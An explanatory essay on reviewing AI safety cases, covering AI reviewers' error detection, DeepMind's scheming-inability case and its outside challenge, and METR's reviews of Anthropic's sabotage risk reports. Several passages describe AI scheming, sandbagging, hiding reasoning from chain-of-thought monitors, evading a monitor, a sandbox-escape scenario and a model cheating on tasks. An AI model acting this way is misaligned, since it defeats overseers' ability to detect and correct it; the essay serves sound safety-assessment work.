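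Low agreement between reviewers can be a good sign when the aim is to find errors. If one reviewer spots the miscounted crashes and another spots the missing argument about retries, their reports have nothing in common, but the developer learns about two errors instead of one. Conference committees also judge novelty and importance, on which competent people can reasonably differ. The NeurIPS results are therefore good evidence that a single committee's verdict is unreliable, but they don't measure what share of errors reviewers catch.

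### What AI reviewers find

AI reviewers were poor at finding errors as recently as the spring of 2025. Son, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *When AI Co-Scientists Fail*, built a test called SPOT from 91 real errors in 83 papers. The papers' authors had acknowledged each error, and each was serious enough for a correction or retraction. The best model, OpenAI's o3, found 21.1% of them. Only 6.1% of the errors it reported matched a known one. The scoring counted the rest as false, though a few may have been genuine. The models also rarely found the same error again when they reviewed a paper several times.

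*FLAWS*, by Xi, Rao and colleagues (November 2025), tested five models on 713 planted errors, each of which invalidated a claim in a machine learning paper. The best model, GPT-5, located 39.1% of them when it could name ten suspicious passages per paper and 19.2% when it could name three. Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues (December 2025) planted 90 errors in their own papers for *To Err Is Human*. Their system, which used GPT-5 and a second pass to remove false alarms, found 60%. Some of the 90 errors were as simple as a miscalculation or a typo in a formula, which may explain much of the difference.

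Results in 2026 were better still. Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale*, report that the AAAI conference's review system found 63.9% of 783 planted flaws, while the same kind of model with a single prompt found 42.9%. Nguyen, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems*, planted errors in papers from eight fields, and the best combination of model and software caught 71.6%. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, found almost the same rate in psychology papers, 71 of 100. Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, compared twelve reviewers on 357 planted errors. Their own system, Skepthical, did best on astrophysics papers, and GPT-5.5 with detailed instructions did best on machine learning papers.

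In *Towards Automating Scientific Review with Google's Paper Assistant Tool* (2026), Jayaram, Tyler and colleagues at Google tested their tool (PAT) on the 29 real errors in SPOT that concern equations or proofs in mathematics and computer science. PAT splits a paper into segments, spends more computing time on the difficult ones and merges the findings. It found 26 of the 29 errors, while a single request to the same underlying model found 16.

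| Test | Errors | Best reviewer | Found | Reported errors judged wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Son and colleagues, May 2025 | 91 real | o3 | 21.1% | 93.9% |
| Xi and colleagues, November 2025 | 713 planted | GPT-5, ten guesses | 39.1% | – |
| Bianchi and colleagues, December 2025 | 90 planted | GPT-5 with a second pass | 60.0% | 16.8% |
| Biswas and colleagues, April 2026 | 783 planted | AAAI's system | 63.9% | – |
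| Nguyen and colleagues, June 2026 | Planted, eight fields | OpenAIReview with GPT-5.5 | 71.6% | – |
| Jayaram and colleagues, June 2026 | 29 real | PAT with Gemini 3.1 Pro | 89.7% | – |
| Litvak, November 2026 | 100 planted | GPT-5.5 | 71.0% | – |
| Zubeldia and colleagues, November 2026 | 177 planted, astrophysics | Skepthical | 70.6% | 2.8% |
| Zubeldia and colleagues, November 2026 | 180 planted, machine learning | GPT-5.5 | 81.1% | 13.0% |

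The rise from 21% to between 70% and 90% is too large for easier tests alone to explain, but the column doesn't show a single trend. Jayaram and colleagues say that their scores aren't directly comparable with the original SPOT results, because their grader accepted a correct description of an error in different words. Some of the retractions could also have been in the training data of a model from 2026. On the other hand, the two papers from November 2026 tested models from the first half of the year, and newer ones may do better.

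These figures aren't directly comparable with the 30% from the *BMJ* trial because the errors were different. The *BMJ* reviewers were looking for mistakes in the design and reporting of clinical trials, while many of the errors in the AI tests were wrong numbers, formulas or citations. A fair comparison would give the same flawed papers to both AI and expert reviewers. Until someone does this with safety cases, the strongest conclusion that seems justified is that a good AI reviewer is probably better than a typical volunteer at checking calculations and internal consistency, and does it in minutes.

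### What AI reviewers need to be told

Zubeldia and colleagues gave three models the same one-sentence request to referee a paper. In astrophysics papers, GPT-5.5 found 60.5% of the planted errors, Claude Opus 4.7 found 36.7% and Gemini 3.1 Pro found 11.9%. Detailed instructions about what to check and how to check it raised Claude's rate to 53.3% and Gemini's to 37.3%, but made almost no difference to GPT-5.5's rate on those papers.

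The instructions mattered even more for Claude Code, an agent that can run programs and fetch papers. With the short request, it read the paper, ran no calculations and found 28.8% of the errors. With the long instructions, it wrote 21 scripts and found 61.0%, including 91.1% of the numerical errors, but it never fetched a cited paper to check a citation. As with COBPeer, reviewers did better when the check was compulsory. Skepthical has to fetch cited papers, and it found 46.7% of the citation errors in astrophysics, compared with 26.7% for Claude Code.

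Fetching papers gave Skepthical no advantage in machine learning, probably because the other models' training data already covered much of that literature. That data can't include a developer's unpublished test results, so to catch the miscounted crashes in Larch's case, an AI reviewer would need the raw logs and an instruction to recount the leaks from them.

AAAI's AI review system found 76.4% of the technical errors that Biswas and colleagues had planted in papers, but only 44.8% of the flaws they had planted in the papers' claims to significance. One stage of the system had found 53.3% of the significance flaws, but the system left some of them out when it compiled its final review. A developer that uses an AI reviewer should probably keep the intermediate notes.

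### Too many true objections

False alarms now look manageable for the best systems. Human experts checked 316 mistakes that Bianchi and colleagues' system had reported in published papers, and confirmed 83.2% of them. For most of the systems that Zubeldia and colleagues tested, AI judges rejected fewer than 10% of the reports, but nobody checked those judgements against a human's. Objections to mathematics were much less reliable. Across the stronger systems, the judges rejected 30% of them in astrophysics and 67% in machine learning.

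These figures are shares of objections. They don't measure the false alarm rate per document, which determines what a clean review proves and can be very different. Skepthical made 106 objections to the 15 astrophysics papers with no planted errors, about seven per paper, and only 2.8% were clearly wrong. Bianchi and colleagues' system reported at least one mistake in 99.2% of 2,500 published papers. Because an AI reviewer almost never gives a clean review, the fact that it found something means very little, and somebody has to decide which findings matter.

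AI reviewers can do part of that sorting. Experts confirmed 263 mistakes for Bianchi and colleagues, and thought 86 of them might affect a paper's results or their interpretation. The system had marked 62 of those 86 as serious, along with 14 others. The marks are useful for deciding what to read first, but a developer that read only the marked findings would have missed 24 of the 86. Litvak didn't measure false alarms, but his top scorer made 512 comments on ten papers, so somebody would have to read about 50 comments per paper to find the seven that matched planted errors.

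The same 2,500 papers had all passed human review at leading machine learning conferences or a journal, yet the system reported an average of 4.66 mistakes in each. If 83.2% of the reports are correct and the system finds 60% of all mistakes, the true average would be about 6.5. This estimate is rough, because the 60% was measured on planted errors and the 83.2% on papers that had at least one apparently serious mistake. Most of the mistakes were minor, but the system reported a potentially serious one in 23.8% of the papers from one conference and 30.8% from the other.

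### AI reviews at real conferences

In autumn 2025, the AAAI conference gave each of the 22,977 papers in its full review one AI review, labelled as such, alongside at least two human ones. The AI reviews took less than a day to produce and cost under $1 per paper. In a survey with 5,834 responses, authors and committee members rated the AI reviews 0.67 points higher than the human ones at identifying technical errors, on a scale from −2 to 2. They also thought the AI reviews contained more technical errors and focused more on minor issues.

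Among the committee members, 46.6% agreed that the AI review had raised something a human would have struggled to catch, and 49.4% agreed that it had missed something a human would probably have caught, which is a reasonable argument for using both. But only 13.8% said that the AI review had changed their evaluation of the paper. Its points may have been mostly minor, or people may have already made up their minds. A voluntary survey can't show which explanation is right, and this one measured what people thought of the reviews, not how many errors the reviews caught.

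Two other conferences offered Google's PAT to authors before they submitted. ICML says its January 2026 trial covered about 4,500 papers and returned comments in around half an hour, and that reviewers never saw the comments. Jayaram and colleagues report that 35.4% of the ICML authors who answered a survey said the tool had found a significant error in their theory, one that took more than an hour to fix. At STOC, a conference on theoretical computer science, the figure was 11.6%. One professor there credited the tool with finding a fatal bug in an algorithm in time to repair it. But only 55.8% of the STOC authors and 64.8% of the ICML authors thought the tool's comments were mostly or entirely factual.

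Authors know their work well enough to dismiss false alarms in such comments quickly, and they have a reason to fix real errors before anyone else sees them. Larch's developer would have the same reason, so a private AI review before publication is easy to recommend. But outsiders would learn nothing from the review unless the developer also published the results.

For its 2026 conference, NeurIPS designed a randomised experiment on human reviewers working with an AI model. For each paper, reviewers get no AI help, open-ended access to a model, or access with structured guidance. Comparing the two kinds of access could show whether guidance improves people's use of an AI assistant as much as it improved Claude Code's use of its tools.

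### Do AI reviewers miss the same errors?

Pooling several AI reviewers helps, but much less than it would if they missed errors independently. Nguyen and colleagues ran the same review software with six models, whose detection rates ranged from 33.0% to 71.6%. Together the six found 83.3% of the errors, whereas independent reviewers with the same detection rates would have found more than 99%. Litvak's systems together found 93 of 100 errors, when independent ones would almost certainly have found them all.

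The overlap depends on how the reviewers work. Zubeldia and colleagues found a correlation of 0.27 between the errors that Skepthical and Claude Code detected in astrophysics papers, falling to about 0.04 for numerical and citation errors. Two systems that check a paper in different ways can therefore complement each other. The highest correlation, 0.54, was between a commercial-style reviewer hosted by Stanford and the pooled findings of three models given only the one-sentence request.

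All seven errors that none of Litvak's systems caught were omissions. In one paper, Litvak had deleted the statement that the researchers had reported all their measures and exclusions, along with the details of their advance registration. A careful reader would ask whether the researchers had tried several analyses and reported the best one, but none of the systems flagged that possibility. Litvak had turned to deletions because his first set of errors was so easy that the models caught nearly all of them.

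This weakness is worrying for reviews of safety cases, where some of the worst flaws are omissions, such as the missing argument about retries in Larch's. The novices with COBPeer were good at noticing missing information because the tool asked them about each item in turn, and an AI reviewer could work through a similar list. The list would help it notice the missing argument if retries were on it, but not a hazard that whoever wrote the list had also overlooked.

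Shared errors are a bigger problem when AI models vote on a verdict than when they pool their findings, because a majority has to notice a real flaw for it to change the verdict, while one reviewer is enough to add it to a pooled list. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) tested nine models from seven families on whether one sentence follows from another, and found that their votes carried about as much information as two independent votes. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), ten judges provided about as much information as 3.5 independent ones, and using different model families, prompt styles or training runs did not remove the shared errors.

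The reviewers may also share blind spots with the author. If a developer uses an AI model to draft its safety case and a similar model to review it, the second may miss what the first missed. Song found that models from two companies caught more errors in AI-written work than two reviews by the model that wrote it, which is consistent with shared blind spots but doesn't prove them. Zubeldia and colleagues' results don't settle the question either. Gemini 3.1 Pro planted the errors in their machine learning papers and then, as a reviewer with detailed instructions, found only 51.1% of them, well behind GPT-5.5 and Claude. But it was also the weakest of the three on the astrophysics papers, where a Claude model had planted the errors, so it may just be a weaker reviewer.

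In any case, planting an error on request is different from making one by mistake. If a model swaps two digits because a researcher told it to, that is no evidence that it would overlook swapped digits. To test the objection properly, researchers would need to collect mistakes that AI authors made unintentionally and compare how often models from the same family, models from other families, and human reviewers catch them.

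## What does a structured challenge to a safety case add?

Reviewers who read a document and comment on it tend to overlook what it leaves out. In a structured challenge, reviewers redo part of the developer's work before they judge it. They describe the system themselves, list the ways it could cause harm, and look for places where the safety case doesn't match their analysis. The nuclear industry was already producing safety cases in the 1950s, but few people have tried to challenge an AI developer's case this way. One of the most thorough attempts, published in April 2026, examined an argument by Google DeepMind.

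### How the method works

The reviewers used claims-argument-evidence (CAE), a notation that lays out a safety case as a diagram of claims, evidence and the arguments that connect them. Bishop and Bloomfield developed it in the 1990s at Adelard, a British consultancy, according to Habli, Alexander and Hawkins in *Safety Cases*. Drawing Larch's case this way would reveal a gap where the argument about retries should be.

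Assurance 2.0, which Bloomfield and Rushby published in 2021, is a broader method for building and examining safety cases. It requires a case to leave no credible doubt that could change the conclusion. A challenge based on it has roughly six steps.

1. Restate the claim, filling in whatever it leaves unspecified. This can take a lot of digging, and *LLMs as Judges* (2025) warns that reviewers who have to dig may end up commenting mainly on the presentation.
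2. Model the system and its setting. For Larch, that means drawing the model, the classifier, the web search tool, the staff who respond to alerts and every group of people with access.
3. List routes to harm before reading the developer's list. Each reviewer does this alone before the group compares notes, so that one person's idea doesn't dominate.
4. Attach defeaters to each claim, each piece of evidence and each link between them.
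5. Weigh the evidence by asking how much more likely it would be if the claim were true than if it were false.
6. Build counter-cases from the most serious doubts. These don't have to show that the system is dangerous.

A defeater can rebut a claim by giving a reason to think it false, or undercut it by showing that the evidence doesn't support it. If a novice got a working recipe from Larch, that would rebut the safety claim. All 2,000 test requests were blunt questions in English, which undercuts the claim but doesn't rebut it, since the leak rate might still be low in real use. *Defeater Cards* (2026) provides a template for reviewers to record which claim a defeater affects, why it matters, how severe its effects could be and what risk remains after the developer responds.

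Adding defeaters doesn't necessarily improve a safety case. Some engineers interviewed for *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024) worried that people add defeaters that could have been ordinary claims, which might make a case look stronger than it is. AI models can now write defeaters in bulk. *Automating Quality Assessment with NLP of LLM-Generated Defeaters* (2026) uses 171 of them, written for a car's cruise control and for the system that protects CERN's Large Hadron Collider. People scored the parts of each defeater as absent, generic, or specific and reasonable. These scores help discard vague objections, but they don't measure what share of a case's flaws the defeaters find.

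The fifth step applies Bayes' rule. Novices using Larch did about as well as novices using a search engine. Suppose this result had a 90% chance if Larch gives no decisive help, and a 60% chance if it does, because one day is often too short for the help to show. The result is then 1.5 times as likely if Larch gives no decisive help, so someone who gave that claim a 50% chance should now give it 60%. If a longer study would miss real help only 10% of the time, the same result would raise the probability to 90%.

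### DeepMind's argument

Phuong and colleagues at DeepMind published their safety case in May 2025. They argued that even if the model Gemini 2.5 Pro were misaligned, it could not cause severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing goals that its developers did not intend. The argument has two branches:

- To cause severe harm, a misaligned model would need both top human-level stealth (skill at acting without its overseers noticing) and basic situational awareness (an understanding of what it is and where it is running).
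- Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of these abilities.

If both statements are true, the conclusion follows, so checking the logic alone would not reveal a problem. DeepMind supported the second branch with five tests of stealth and eleven of situational awareness. The stealth requirement in the first branch rests on an analogy with employees. Ordinary oversight has stopped all but the most skilled people from sabotaging their company, so a model under similar oversight would need about as much skill as those people to succeed.

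Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) challenged this argument in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*. Six people each spent about a day a week on it for three months, or roughly four person-months in total. DeepMind clarified its main claim before they started and could comment on a draft near the end, but was otherwise not involved. METR worked much more closely with Anthropic on its reviews. Bloomfield helped create both CAE and Assurance 2.0, so the paper's favourable assessment of the method comes partly from one of its inventors.

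### What the reviewers found

The reviewers had trouble as soon as they tried to restate the claim. The text of DeepMind's paper is about scheming, but the main claim in its diagram covers any severe harm that a misaligned model might cause. They understood from DeepMind that the broad wording was deliberate, because DeepMind expected oversight to prevent severe harm whether or not the model was scheming. The paper also didn't define severe harm, so the reviewers chose their own threshold: losses above $1 billion, more than 100 deaths or thousands of casualties in a single incident. It didn't specify whether "internal deployment" meant use within DeepMind or throughout Google, which has about 185,000 employees.

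They modeled the system as eleven components, including the memory, the tools, the monitors, the people who assign tasks and those who can intervene. DeepMind had tested only one of these, the language model. This matters because the other components can supply what the language model lacks. A model that fails to work out where it is running might be told in its instructions, and software that chains together many harmless-looking actions might do something harmful without any single step setting off an alarm.

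The reviewers then looked for routes to severe harm that didn't require both stealth and situational awareness. In one scenario, a safety researcher tests an AI agent in a sandbox but mistakenly gives it a privileged account and unrestricted internet access. The agent finds passwords, copies them to an outside server and establishes itself there. Stealth would help, but the agent might succeed without it. Sandboxes do fail, as OpenAI's did in 2026. Still, scenarios that begin with an employee's mistake are a stronger objection to the broad claim in DeepMind's diagram than to the company's narrower argument about scheming.

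The reviewers also found counterexamples to the idea that people under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm, including two incidents that required no stealth. On July 19, 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in the UK alone. On August 1, 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital lost over $460 million after it deployed faulty code that sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes.

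CrowdStrike is a good counter-example to the literal claim. Knight Capital is weaker, because its loss was less than half of the reviewers' own $1 billion threshold. Both incidents were accidents. They show that a single change can do enormous damage once it has been accepted, but a saboteur would still have to make the change look innocent. The reviewers briefly mention a case closer to sabotage, in which a trader at the bank Société Générale hid unauthorised bets. DeepMind could also reply that it had set a higher bar for severe harm. An earlier DeepMind paper described such harm as serious enough to "significantly harm humanity", and crashed computers may not meet that standard.

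Some of the most solid objections came from checking the sources. DeepMind's diagram cites "threat modelling and examples" for the claim about employees, but the reviewers found only a short paragraph asserting it. DeepMind also cited a paper by Ngo and colleagues to show that severe harm requires situational awareness, although that paper describes other alignment failures that don't require it.

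The reviewers were similarly sceptical of the number of tests. Nine of the eleven tests of situational awareness followed the same pattern, in which the model had to realise that it couldn't finish a task without changing a configuration file. The reviewers counted these nine as one test, which left about three distinct tests. They considered only two of the five stealth tests strong evidence. One required the model to hide traces of its actions, and the other required it to phrase forbidden content so that a monitor would miss it.

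They concluded that the results gave "moderate" support to the narrow claims that Gemini 2.5 Pro did not reliably show top human-level stealth or situational awareness on these particular tests. Support for the broad claims, that it lacked the stealth and awareness that would matter in real use, was only "weak". They didn't put numbers on these judgements because the probabilities would have been very subjective and the tests overlapped.

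### The three counter-cases

The first counter-case is that DeepMind's tests can't show that the model lacks dangerous abilities. It has six parts, and the reviewers thought any one of them could establish it if strong enough. For example, the model might have been sandbagging, which auditors have found hard to detect even when they are looking for it. It might also have understood its situation but chosen not to act on it, and a test that only records actions couldn't distinguish that from a failure to understand.

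The second is about human oversight. DeepMind hadn't specified who would check the model's work, how quickly they could intervene or who could shut it down. An AI system works faster than an employee, may produce more than people can read, and can run as many copies with the same flaws. Its overseers also get tired and come to trust it. In one of DeepMind's tests, models swayed people's decisions 35–56% of the time without being detected.

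In the third, the reviewers argue that no test of a model is enough without evidence about the company that runs it. They want assurance that DeepMind controls changes to the model after testing, protects the test software from tampering, gives someone the power to stop a deployment, and employs competent safety staff.

This last argument, and parts of the first, could be made against nearly any published AI safety case. The reviewers note that systems capable of severe harm typically have to show a probability of failure of around one in a billion, which testing alone can't establish. Even if every test were independent and perfectly realistic, 95% confidence would require about 3 billion tests without a failure. That is a good reason not to rely on tests alone, but if every case would fail this standard, failing it doesn't show whether DeepMind's case is better or worse than others. Barrett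 and colleagues acknowledge that the gaps reflect the state of the field rather than a particular fault of DeepMind's. A developer can learn more from their specific objections, such as the nine tests that were really one.

### How much did the structure add?

Before the structured work began, each reviewer read DeepMind's paper alone and wrote down any doubts. Together, these notes contained many of the concerns the team later developed, and the reviewers could already see that the case was incomplete. Reviewers with more experience of AI, testing and safety engineering spotted more. The reviewers say that if they had been in close contact with DeepMind, they could have quickly rejected the case on grounds they found very early and asked for the missing information.

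This comparison probably makes unstructured reading look better than it is, because the reviewers had studied CAE and Assurance 2.0 the week before. It is also impossible to count how many concerns the structured steps added, because the paper prints only the early doubts that the team never followed up. There were four:

- DeepMind considered whether the model could scheme, but not whether it was inclined to.
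- It treated scheming as an ability that a model either has or lacks, when a model might have it in part.
- A model doesn't need stealth if nobody is monitoring it effectively.
- DeepMind called its case an argument from inability, but its discussion of oversight suggested an argument from control.

The reviewers' six weeks of structured analysis left out some objections from their first reading, though they considered these significant and might have developed them with more time.

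The structure seems to have added mostly detail and support. A quick reader might suspect that some of the eleven tests are alike, but showing that nine of them are requires going through them. Two reviewers also worked through every step of the argument and listed 20 defeaters, ten of which DeepMind had already noted. Five of the other ten involve the difference between the model DeepMind tested and the system people would use, which is easier to see after drawing the eleven components. A fair test of the method would give one team the structured steps and another the same number of hours without them.

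The step that produced the "moderate" and "weak" ratings was less useful. The two reviewers who weighed the evidence found that doing so made them think harder, but that the outputs "were not directly useful", and recommended the step only if time permits. The team skipped a check on established theories because DeepMind had cited none, and didn't assess overall confidence because too many defeaters were still open.

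The reviewers also couldn't tell whether DeepMind's case had supported a decision or was a research exercise. The document that accompanied Gemini 2.5 Pro cites the case, but DeepMind's later safety framework describes its approach to misalignment as exploratory. The reviewers judged the case as if it had supported a decision. By that standard, DeepMind's failure to publish a hazard log or a target for acceptable risk is a serious omission, but few people would expect either in a research paper. The review also came too late to influence any decision about Gemini 2.5 Pro. DeepMind had claimed that its case would hold for immediate successors within four months, and the review appeared almost a year after the case did.

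The paper also doesn't include a reply from DeepMind, so readers can't tell how many of the objections are false alarms. The reviewers recommend several rounds of challenge and response, which would help to settle this.

### The Nimrod safety case

On September 2, 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft, XV230, caught fire over Afghanistan and exploded, killing all 14 people on board. Fuel had leaked onto a hot pipe in a part of the aircraft that the crew couldn't reach and that had no automatic fire suppression. The Ministry of Defence had outsourced the aircraft's safety case to the manufacturer, which had concluded that the aircraft was safe.

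Haddon-Cave, the judge who led the official inquiry, the Nimrod Review, reports in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (2017) that the Nimrod safety case left 40% of the risks open or not properly mitigated, including the one that killed the crew. The contractors handed it over, and officials signed it off, during a PowerPoint session. The project had an independent adviser, the defence technology company QinetiQ, but that didn't prevent the sign-off. The inquiry called the safety case "riddled with errors" and "virtually worthless as a safety tool" (quoted in *Developing Compelling Safety Cases*, 2025).

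A reviewer could have objected to this document without a sophisticated counter-case, just by applying a rule from Assurance 2.0. The rule is that nobody may accept a case with open defeaters unless someone has assessed, communicated and accepted the remaining risk. Applying it would have meant asking about the open 40%. The same rule produced one of the objections to DeepMind's case, which listed its own defeaters but didn't explain why the remaining risks were acceptable. But a rule like this works only if somebody enforces it, and an independent adviser won't necessarily do so.

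The contractors also never involved the pilots and engineers at the Nimrod's home base, very few of whom knew the safety case existed. The people who fly and repair an aircraft are likely to know about leaks that don't appear in its design documents. Similarly, a reviewer who wanted to find out who could reach Larch without its classifier would benefit from asking the engineers who manage its accounts.

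Haddon-Cave doesn't think a formal notation solves these problems. He warns that Goal Structuring Notation, the main alternative to CAE, starts from the goal of showing that something is safe, so people can reason backwards from the answer they want. He has also seen diagrams yards long, and thinks their complexity gives false comfort. Yet he calls safety cases "invaluable" when people use them properly. His inquiry recommended keeping them, renaming them "risk cases" and giving front-line staff a major role in writing them.

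### Do safety cases work?

Nancy Leveson, an MIT professor who studies accidents in complex systems, argues more generally that safety cases invite confirmation bias, because their authors start from the conclusion that the system is safe and look for evidence to support it. A regulator who reads the safety case may then adopt the same thinking instead of challenging it. In 2011 she also wrote that some industries with safety cases, such as offshore oil, had experienced "much higher accident rates".

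In a review of Leveson's paper *The use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation*, Wilkinson replied that Leveson gave no source for the claim about accident rates and that published North Sea data didn't support it. He accepted that confirmation bias is a problem, but said British and Australian offshore regulators deal with it by rigorously challenging each case. He also cited a 2003 literature review that found good support for the view that Britain's offshore rules had improved how companies identify and control hazards. Some of those companies had never examined their operations so systematically before.

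Wilkinson was not neutral, since he had helped to develop the British system and had been the main architect of Australia's offshore regulator. The 2003 review was about perceived benefits, which are weaker evidence than accident rates. But Wilkinson was right to object to an accident claim without a source. He also agreed with Leveson that there had been few rigorous studies. Major accidents are rare, and it is hard to separate the effect of a safety case from everything else a company does.

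Another engineer, Ladkin, questioned how serious the bias is, asking why the people who approve civil aircraft designs on a regulator's behalf aren't badly affected by it (*NYTimes: The Next Accident Awaits*, a 2014 discussion on a mailing list for safety engineers). The question is reasonable, but civil aviation has detailed rules and long experience of similar aircraft, and AI developers have no equivalent.

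Barrett and colleagues took Leveson's advice and set out to show that DeepMind's system was not safe to deploy. This should counteract a developer's bias, but it could create the opposite one, because a reviewer looking for reasons to reject a case will probably find some. Wilkinson's answer depends on an offshore regulator's power to refuse to accept a safety case until the company supplies what is missing. Barrett and colleagues didn't have that power, so they had to work around the gaps.

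Habli and colleagues, who have worked on safety cases for years, found that hardly anyone has tested whether the method works. The main study of its effectiveness relied entirely on existing literature and on interviews in which people described their own experience. Other evidence consists of accounts of big projects that used safety cases and turned out well. Habli and colleagues ask whether the same money would do more good if engineers spent it on something else, such as following detailed technical standards, but they don't conclude that safety cases are useless.

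One proposed study would compare three approaches to aircraft software: a structured safety case, a detailed log of hazards, and the records required by an established software standard. Researchers would test which approach best improved engineers' understanding of the hazards, then count safety incidents over five years of operation. Such a study would be expensive, and if it were done for AI, the systems would change long before the five years were over.

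### Can reviewers spot bad arguments?

It should be much easier to test whether reviewers notice faulty reasoning in a safety case. Greenwell, Knight and colleagues come closest to measuring this in *A Taxonomy of Fallacies in System Safety Arguments*. Two of them separately read three real safety cases, which covered reducing the vertical distance between aircraft over Europe, managing European airspace as a whole, and storing radioactive waste in Swiss clay.

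| Safety case | Reviewer A | Reviewer B | Different fallacies | On both lists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft separation | 15 | 18 | 29 | 4 |
| Whole airspace | 10 | 8 | 14 | 4 |
| Radioactive waste | 3 | 0 | 2 | 0 |

The reviewers later agreed that one of the three objections to the radioactive waste case was mistaken, which is why only two remain.

The overlap in the aircraft separation case was low partly because the case repeated one faulty inference many times and reviewer A stopped marking it after the first few. But even with that type of fallacy excluded, reviewer A found 10 fallacies and reviewer B found 3, with none in common. Some of this disagreement could come from labelling, because a single bad step can fit the definition of several fallacies.

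The capture-recapture formula gives an estimate of 10 × 8 / 4 = 20 fallacies in the whole-airspace case, of which the two reviewers together found 14. The estimate is very rough because only four fallacies were found by both, but it suggests that a single reader, even one who has studied fallacies, can miss about half of those in a two-page diagram.

Greenwell and colleagues turned their findings into a list of 33 fallacies for reviewers to check for, and planned controlled trials in which students and engineers would look for fallacies with or without the list. No results from such trials seem to have appeared in the debate. *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments* (Hobbs, 2015) describes a different experiment, which tested whether the notation people use affects the structure of the arguments they write.

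In *Formal Assurance Arguments*, Graydon considered whether a computer could do the checking instead. He reviewed 20 papers that proposed translating safety arguments, or similar ones, into formal logic, and found no substantial evidence in any of them that the benefits outweighed the costs. How well people spot errors of pure logic in safety arguments "remains unknown", so nobody can say how much better a computer would do. But the seven kinds of fallacy that Greenwell and colleagues found were mistakes such as using irrelevant evidence, leaving out important evidence or writing ambiguously, and none was strictly an error of logic. A program that checks only whether conclusions follow from premises would miss them, just as it would accept DeepMind's two-branch argument without checking whether either branch was true.

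## What have outside reviews of AI developers' risk reports found and changed?

The team that challenged DeepMind's case worked mostly on its own from a published paper. METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports better show what a review can change, because METR saw unpublished material, discussed its objections with Anthropic's staff, and recorded which ones it later dropped.

### The pilot report, October 2025

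In their pilot report, Bowman and colleagues considered nine ways in which Claude Opus 4 could sabotage its developer or others, such as putting backdoors in code or poisoning the training data of later models. Much of their argument depended on the general claims that Opus 4 was unreliable on complex tasks that took more than tens of minutes, couldn't reliably hide its reasoning on complex tasks, and was unlikely to have dangerous goals that persisted from one conversation to the next.

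For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic shared the unredacted report, sample data from its alignment tests and internal evidence about the model's autonomy. METR also asked Anthropic to complete a checklist of assumptions that the argument depended on, as it had done with OpenAI when it evaluated GPT-5. Several of the assumptions concerned the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers. If a developer penalises a model in training for writing down bad intentions, the model may keep the intentions but stop writing them down, and a monitor that reads the chain of thought will then miss them.

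Anthropic first said it had put negligible training pressure on the chain of thought. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked further, found evidence that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of the report. Someone with only the document would have struggled to find this factual mistake.

METR's main remaining disagreement was about misalignment that leaves no written trace. Training could make bad behaviour habitual, so the model wouldn't need to reason about it in words. A model could learn to recognise tests in the same way, which would make Anthropic's alignment tests less informative than the company thought. METR wasn't much reassured by auditing games such as the one with a concealed reward-hacking objective, because the planted behaviours were so broad and easy to trigger. It still agreed that the risk was low, partly because Opus 4 had limited capabilities.

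METR could check only some of what Anthropic told it. It couldn't directly verify Anthropic's estimates of how much more computing power, adjusted for better algorithms, went into Opus 4 than into earlier models. Interviewing employees who hadn't seen the company's checklist answers is a good way to catch misleading answers. METR had permission to do this but interviewed only one such employee before publishing. That employee's account was broadly consistent with the checklist.

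### How the internal review differed

Anthropic's Alignment Stress-Testing team, whose job includes criticising the company's own safety arguments, also reviewed the pilot. Ziegler and Hubinger wrote the team's review, which Bowman and colleagues published alongside METR's.

The two teams did not search for flaws independently. METR received a draft of the internal review soon after starting its own, and it also saw internal reviews of both later reports. This probably saved time, but nobody can use the overlap between their objections to estimate how many flaws both teams missed.

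Employees have better access than outside reviewers. In its risk report on Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic said that the Stress-Testing team and other technical staff could already read the redacted text, and that some outside reviewers would be able to. A colleague with a doubt can also ask whoever ran the experiment, whereas METR has to know what to request. But colleagues are more likely to share the authors' assumptions, and they work for the company that benefits if the report is accepted.

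Readers also have more reason to believe an outside reviewer than an internal team about material they can't see. METR confirmed that Anthropic had marked every redaction in the pilot report, and judged that Anthropic's reasons for the redactions were justified on balance. It also recommended that Anthropic summarise some redacted evidence about the differences between its models, and Anthropic added some of this to the published version.

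Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, adds a third kind of reviewer by including Claude's own review of the misalignment assessment. Claude may well spot mistakes in the reasoning, but its approval is weak evidence that Claude models are aligned, since a misaligned model would also have a reason to approve.

### Claude Opus 4.6, March 2026

In February 2026, Anthropic made a similar claim about a more capable model. It described the risk that misaligned actions by Claude Opus 4.6 would substantially enable a catastrophe as "very low but not negligible". For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report*, Anthropic shared five passages that it had redacted from the public version and answered more than two dozen questions. METR finished a draft review in two weeks.

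METR doubted that Anthropic's alignment tests were sensitive enough. Anthropic hadn't analysed in depth how often Opus 4.6 recognised that a scenario was artificial, or how that affected the results. In its own tests of how long a task each model could complete, METR found 19 runs in which Opus 4.6 cheated, compared with five for Opus 4.5, though the set-ups and checks differed. METR thought Anthropic might have missed other misbehaviour, some of it possibly worse. It said it was uncertain about Anthropic's claim that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to be able to hide misaligned goals from an alignment assessment.

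METR also objected that Anthropic had very little evidence of an upper limit on what the model could do by itself. The main evidence was a survey of 16 employees, which METR didn't expect to catch dangerous new capabilities reliably.

One of the mistakes had probably made the model look more dangerous than it was. Anthropic told METR privately that a test of covert sabotage had methodological problems and that the model's true score was probably lower than reported. METR became slightly less worried about the model's skill at sabotage, but slightly more worried that other experiments in the report had undetected mistakes.

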